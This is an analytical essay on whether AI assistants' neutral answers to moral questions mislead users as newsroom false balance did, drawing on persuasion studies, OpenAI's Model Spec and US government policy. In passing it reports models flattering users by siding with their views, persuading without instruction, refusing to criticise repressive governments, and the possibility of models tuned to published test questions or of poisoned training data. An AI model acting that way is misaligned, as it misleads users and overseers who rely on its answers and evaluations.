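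AI models can persuade people even when they aren't told to. Stray describes a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and others in which people talked about politics with several models that were told only to include their "own subjective thoughts". Support for Joe Biden rose by up to two percentage points. But Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of ordinary conversations in which the effect was too small to detect, so the influence of everyday use remains uncertain.

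In the best-known experiment on a moral question, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) tested how ChatGPT's advice affects people's judgment. They had noticed that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed 767 Americans an argument ChatGPT had written for or against the sacrifice, then asked for their own judgment. People tended to follow the argument they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. About four in five said the argument had not affected them. Labels may not help much either, since another study cited by Pradhan and colleagues found that warning people about a flattering model changed their opinion of the model but did not reliably reduce its influence.

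These experiments compare slanted answers with each other or with ordinary ones. None of them tests how people are affected when an assistant gives a balanced answer to a question that deserves a plain one. The experiments with news readers suggest that people would think the question more open than it is, but those readers saw quotations about vaccines, films and economics. Researchers could test the same effect on a moral question by asking an assistant whether child marriage violates human rights, showing some people a plain yes and others a balanced summary, and comparing what the two groups then believe.

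## How far the comparison between newsrooms and AI assistants holds

Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet, so the worry that neutral answers mislead people about moral questions rests mostly on what happened in the press. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Balanced reports misled audiences on questions where one side had much stronger reasons.
2. They did so because journalists counted sides instead of weighing reasons, and took their list of open disputes from political leaders.
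3. An assistant that takes no stance by default also counts sides and takes its list of disputes from political leaders.
4. The assistant will therefore mislead its users in the same way.

### Testing the premises

The experiments with news readers are good evidence that balanced reports mislead people about facts, usually modestly. The evidence that they mislead people about moral questions is much weaker, because newspapers that covered civil rights badly more often left out one side or openly supported the other than balanced the two.

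A defender of the argument can reply that when a broadcaster stages a debate, audiences conclude that informed people disagree, whatever the subject. But how much this matters depends on what the audience already knows. Few people who hear a defence of slavery will start to doubt that slavery is wrong. Many people in rich countries, however, have never heard of debt bondage, which forces people to work for a lender to pay off a debt, sometimes an inherited one, on terms that may never let them finish. A 1956 United Nations convention lists it among practices similar to slavery. If someone new to the subject asks an assistant about it and reads that critics call it exploitation while others see a customary arrangement between families, they have little else to go on and may well decide that the matter is open. So the premise probably extends to moral questions, but mainly to unfamiliar ones.

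Reporters tended to follow political leaders in deciding what was in dispute, as they did with Vietnam, climate change and waterboarding, but this only partly explains why balance misled people. Reporters also quoted two sides for other reasons, including the deadlines and libel suits that Tuchman described. An assistant has no evening deadline, and its model was trained on much of the published research. If lack of time was the main problem, an assistant could do better than the newspapers of the 1990s.

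Self-protection is a harder motive for AI companies to escape. One of the three aims OpenAI lists in its October 2025 Model Spec is to keep its "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A neutral answer about euthanasia helps protect the company, much as quotation marks helped protect the reporters Tuchman studied. The neutral answer may still be right, but OpenAI has a reason to prefer it whether or not the question is open.

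OpenAI's written rule calls for "significant viewpoints from reliable sources", in the February 2025 wording quoted by TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. This would exclude a fringe claim that has no good source, so the rule is not simply to count sides. The same edition of the rulebook approves a plain yes to "Do Black lives matter?", although someone counting sides would have found two. OpenAI's model answer on taxes does give each side one paragraph, but researchers have found that assistants often take a side on contested questions, so assistants count sides at most occasionally.

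Political leaders may influence assistants more, though indirectly. A model learns from text that journalists and officials wrote, and probably learns from it which questions they treated as disputed. Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought wars over Nagorno-Karabakh. Stray describes research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models' answers about which country the region belongs to depended on whether she asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds, found leading models twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments. Neither result shows why the models behaved as they did. But these results and the earlier finding that models hedged about some peoples' rights more than others' are what one would expect if models learn what is disputed from text that governments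 have influenced.

If that is right, press coverage of waterboarding is a better precedent than coverage of climate change. An assistant is unlikely to devote half of an answer about the causes of warming to climate sceptics' views. It is more likely to become cautious when a powerful government denies an accusation, as American newspapers did in covering waterboarding after 2002.

### How a conversation differs from a newspaper

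Even if the premises held completely, the conclusion would follow only if assistants resembled newspapers in every other relevant way. They don't, and not all of the differences favour neutrality.

Unlike a newspaper reader, someone using an AI assistant can ask follow-up questions. After a neutral answer about abortion, a user can ask which argument philosophers find hardest to answer, or request the best case for one side. This strengthens the case for neutrality, because the first answer doesn't have to cover everything. But people can only ask for what they suspect is missing, and a user who has just learned that debt bondage exists is unlikely to ask whether a treaty prohibits it. Follow-up questions therefore help most on familiar subjects, where a neutral answer was already least likely to mislead.

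An assistant also reaches very many people with one policy. When Memphis newspapers excused a lynching, Wells could cite the *Chicago Tribune* against them. A wrong moral verdict from ChatGPT would reach a large share of the people who asked, with no competing editorial beside it. That is a strong reason to withhold verdicts on contested questions, but not to present settled questions as open, since that mistake would spread just as far. Competition between companies would help only a little. Stray thinks people are free to build assistants that take a stand, but he worries about directing citizens into "congenial filter bubbles", where they hear mainly what they already believe.

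The Boykoffs could count climate articles because newspapers keep public archives, but most conversations with assistants are private. Researchers can send test questions, as several teams have, but they can't read the answers ordinary users received. If assistants gave misleading answers on a subject for years, outsiders would have a harder time proving it than they would with newspapers.

The lack of a byline is another reason for assistants to stay neutral. Readers of a signed column can look up the columnist's earlier work and discount the opinion accordingly. An assistant has no such record, and its verdict can read like an entry in a reference book. An unsigned answer still has a standpoint, as Rosen would point out. The remedy is for the company to publish its standpoint, as OpenAI partly does in the Model Spec, which doesn't require the assistant to offer an opinion on abortion.

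The case for neutrality is weaker for chatbots than for newspapers because a chatbot can change its next reply to please the user, while a newspaper can't adjust an article to please one reader. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra mostly sided with whichever view the user was leaning towards. A neutral default that shifts in this way fails the users who most need to hear the other side. The Spec forbids this, but a written rule won't prevent it if training rewards agreement. Giving the model firm opinions might not solve the problem either, since models also change their stated positions when a prompt argues against them.

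The case is weaker still when users can't tell that an assistant has been changed. A proprietor can slant a newspaper, but every reader gets the same paper and critics can compare it with others. When a developer slants an assistant, each user sees only their own conversation. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI promises to be open with ChatGPT users when it significantly adapts the model's behaviour, for instance to comply with local laws, and especially when human rights may be at stake. It encourages developers to do the same but doesn't require it. The more people expect assistants to be neutral, the more a developer can gain by presenting a slanted one as neutral. Neutrality is therefore most valuable in products where users can find out who has changed the defaults.

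### The case against moral verdicts from institutions

But institutions that take moral stands can also be badly wrong. In January 1966 *Time* magazine published an unsigned essay called "The Homosexual in America", which described homosexuality as nothing but "a pernicious sickness". The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. At the time of the essay, every state except Illinois made gay sex a crime, and most of the public disapproved of it. An editor who went by the law, public opinion or expert agreement would have thought the question settled.

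A balanced essay would have been better than that one. The next year, CBS broadcast a documentary on homosexuality with largely hostile narration, but viewers also heard the novelist Gore Vidal argue that homosexuality was as natural as heterosexuality.

Cases like this support a rival to the argument from precedent. On this view, a company that gives moral verdicts is a worse risk than one that gives too much space to a bad argument. Institutions that announced moral verdicts have sometimes been confidently wrong after excluding the people who could have corrected them. A company that settled moral questions for hundreds of millions of people could repeat the mistake on a larger scale, while false balance at least leaves the better argument where people can find it.

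As a further reason, Stray doubts that the people who design AI products could ever work out the right moral position on all questions, "present and future, across every country and culture". He also draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks citizens should treat opponents as adversaries to compete with, not enemies to destroy. Stray warns that a society that excludes people with repugnant views from ordinary politics risks settling its conflicts by power alone.

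In a passage of its 2026 edition that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". The passage concerns personal choices, such as sending an angry email, but the reasoning extends to moral questions. A company confident that people will one day condemn factory farming would have a reason to give users the facts about factory farms, but it would not be entitled to answer as if they had already agreed.

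The rival argument also has weaknesses. Its examples are selective, since the BBC also took a stand when Greene said it should not be impartial about racism, and he was right. Nobody has counted how often such verdicts turned out well. People may also notice a wrong verdict sooner than a misleading balance, as the newspapers' apologies over civil rights suggest. But a newsroom can learn from people only if they are able to complain, and in 1966 a gay government employee risked dismissal by signing a letter to *Time*.

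The claim that false balance leaves the better argument in view also depends on the assistant stating that argument properly. If an answer about debt bondage gives critics of the practice only one vague sentence, the user sees little of the case against it.

Part of *Time*'s error was factual, and the magazine could have checked it. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had given personality tests to thirty gay men and thirty straight men, none of them psychiatric patients. Experts who read the results without knowing whose they were could not tell the two groups apart. One study could not overturn the official diagnosis, but it was a good reason not to treat the diagnosis as beyond question. The essay could have been more accurate without anyone at the magazine changing their moral views.

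The rival argument seems right about euthanasia, because a company that gave the wrong verdict would do more harm than one that described the dispute well. It is much less persuasive about debt bondage. The treaty, the testimony of bonded workers and several very different moral traditions all condemn that practice, and its defenders often profit from it. OpenAI's exception for slavery would probably cover debt bondage if the model recognised it as a form of slavery, but the wording doesn't guarantee that.

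### Government pressure for neutrality

Governments also influence companies' decisions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. However, the order is not itself neutral about DEI, because it calls DEI a dogma.

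The order remains in force, but agencies apply it differently. In a memo of 20 October 2026, the Pentagon told buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them standard contract language. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, took a milder approach in a clause effective from 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

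The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed going beyond government purchases. In a draft policy statement of July 2026, it says that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. Comments closed on 31 July. *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (PYMNTS, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether or when it would adopt the statement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the agency to withdraw the statement, objecting that the FTC would judge which answers are accurate enough and could put informal pressure on developers (EFF, 2026).

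According to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral*, OpenAI denied that its February 2025 changes were a response to the Trump administration and attributed them to a long-held belief in giving users more control. The changes came five months before the order. Still, a company that wants federal contracts now has a financial reason to treat a question as open when the administration says it is. This makes the premise about political leaders more plausible than the training text alone would.

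### Practices that could transfer, and their costs

Journalists also developed practices that reduce false balance, and assistants could adopt at least four of them. The death penalty is a useful test because people disagree about both its effects and its morality.

An assistant could say how much evidence supports each claim. Asked whether governments should abolish the death penalty, it might write that supporters believe executions deter murder and opponents doubt it. This would help the user more if the assistant added that the US National Research Council reviewed the studies in 2012 and concluded that they could not show whether executions raised murder rates, lowered them or made no difference. The assistant could also report that about half of Americans support the death penalty, but this figure shows only how popular the death penalty is, and users might take it as a reason to agree.

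This practice would make answers longer, and someone would have to keep the figures up to date. A model answering from its training data may also get a figure wrong or misstate how common a view is. Stray warns that an adversary could plant text in that data to make a position look more widely held than it is. The assistant should therefore look up such figures in named reviews and surveys, though this makes each answer slower and more expensive. Koehler also found that accurate numbers don't cancel the effect of two matched quotations.

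Separating factual from moral disagreement would have fewer drawbacks, because it mainly changes how the assistant organises an answer. After describing the evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime, the assistant could explain that people also disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die, and whether a state that sometimes convicts innocent people may execute anyone. A user who cares only about what murderers deserve would see that the deterrence studies can't settle that question.

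The separation is never complete. Stray quotes guidance for intelligence analysts, which says that even those who follow objective procedures need some framework to interpret incomplete data, and that every framework brings biases. An answer about the death penalty, for example, leans one way or the other depending on whether it opens with an exonerated prisoner or a murdered child. The practice may also reduce trust in OpenAI. If one side of a dispute relies on more false claims than the other, an assistant that corrects them all will look partisan to that side. OpenAI should accept this, since the alternative is to leave some false claims uncorrected just because one side makes more of them.

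OpenAI could also publish its reasons for classifying particular questions. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI says a public Spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and that published rules constrain the company because it has to make any change explicit. These benefits don't yet extend to most classifications. An entry on debt bondage could say the assistant should call it wrong, cite the 1956 convention and the arguments against slavery, and explain how to recognise a case. An entry on euthanasia could explain why the question is open and what might change that. Ofcom similarly explained why a programme could call "go back" racist without inviting anyone to defend the phrase.

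No list could cover every controversial question. Stray expects a widely used system to face thousands or millions that nobody foresaw, so the entries would have to describe types of question and leave the model to apply them. Lobbyists, including governments that buy OpenAI's products, could also press for changes to particular entries, and OpenAI might lose business in countries where an entry offended officials or customers. These are real drawbacks, but OpenAI already faces such pressure, and if the entries were public, outsiders could see when it had led to a rewrite.

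Most users would never read the list. The FTC's proposal raises the same problem for other disclosures. According to the National Law Review, the agency would expect disclosures to be clear, prominent and strong enough to counter any contrary impression from marketing or product design. A long document on a company's website might not be enough. When someone asks why an assistant answered one moral question plainly and not another, it could also give its reason in the conversation, in a sentence or two.

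A correction procedure would require the most resources of the four. OpenAI already takes public feedback, and says it treats training a model to behave inconsistently with the Spec as a serious bug. But someone who thinks the Spec itself misclassifies child marriage can't expect a decision on the complaint. Under a newsroom-style procedure, the company would accept complaints about a classification, publish a decision with reasons by a fixed date, and retest its models on the question.

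Organised campaigns could overwhelm such a procedure, so the company would have to judge complaints by their reasons rather than their number. It would also be slow, since OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and users might wait months after a ruling before the answers changed. An outside reviewer would make the rulings more credible, as Ofcom did in the Munchetty case, but the company would have to give up some control. Meta's Oversight Board shows that a technology company can pay for such a body, though critics will ask how independent it can be of its funder.

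Newspapers can print a correction where readers of the original article may see it. An AI company would find it harder to reach the people who received a faulty answer, because it would have to keep records of who asked what, and many users would reasonably object. It could instead publish its models' answers to a fixed set of moral questions and update them whenever the rules or the model change. Researchers could then count shifts in those answers, much as the Boykoffs counted articles. The company would also need to let outsiders ask unlisted questions, since it could train a model to do well on the published ones without improving its other answers.
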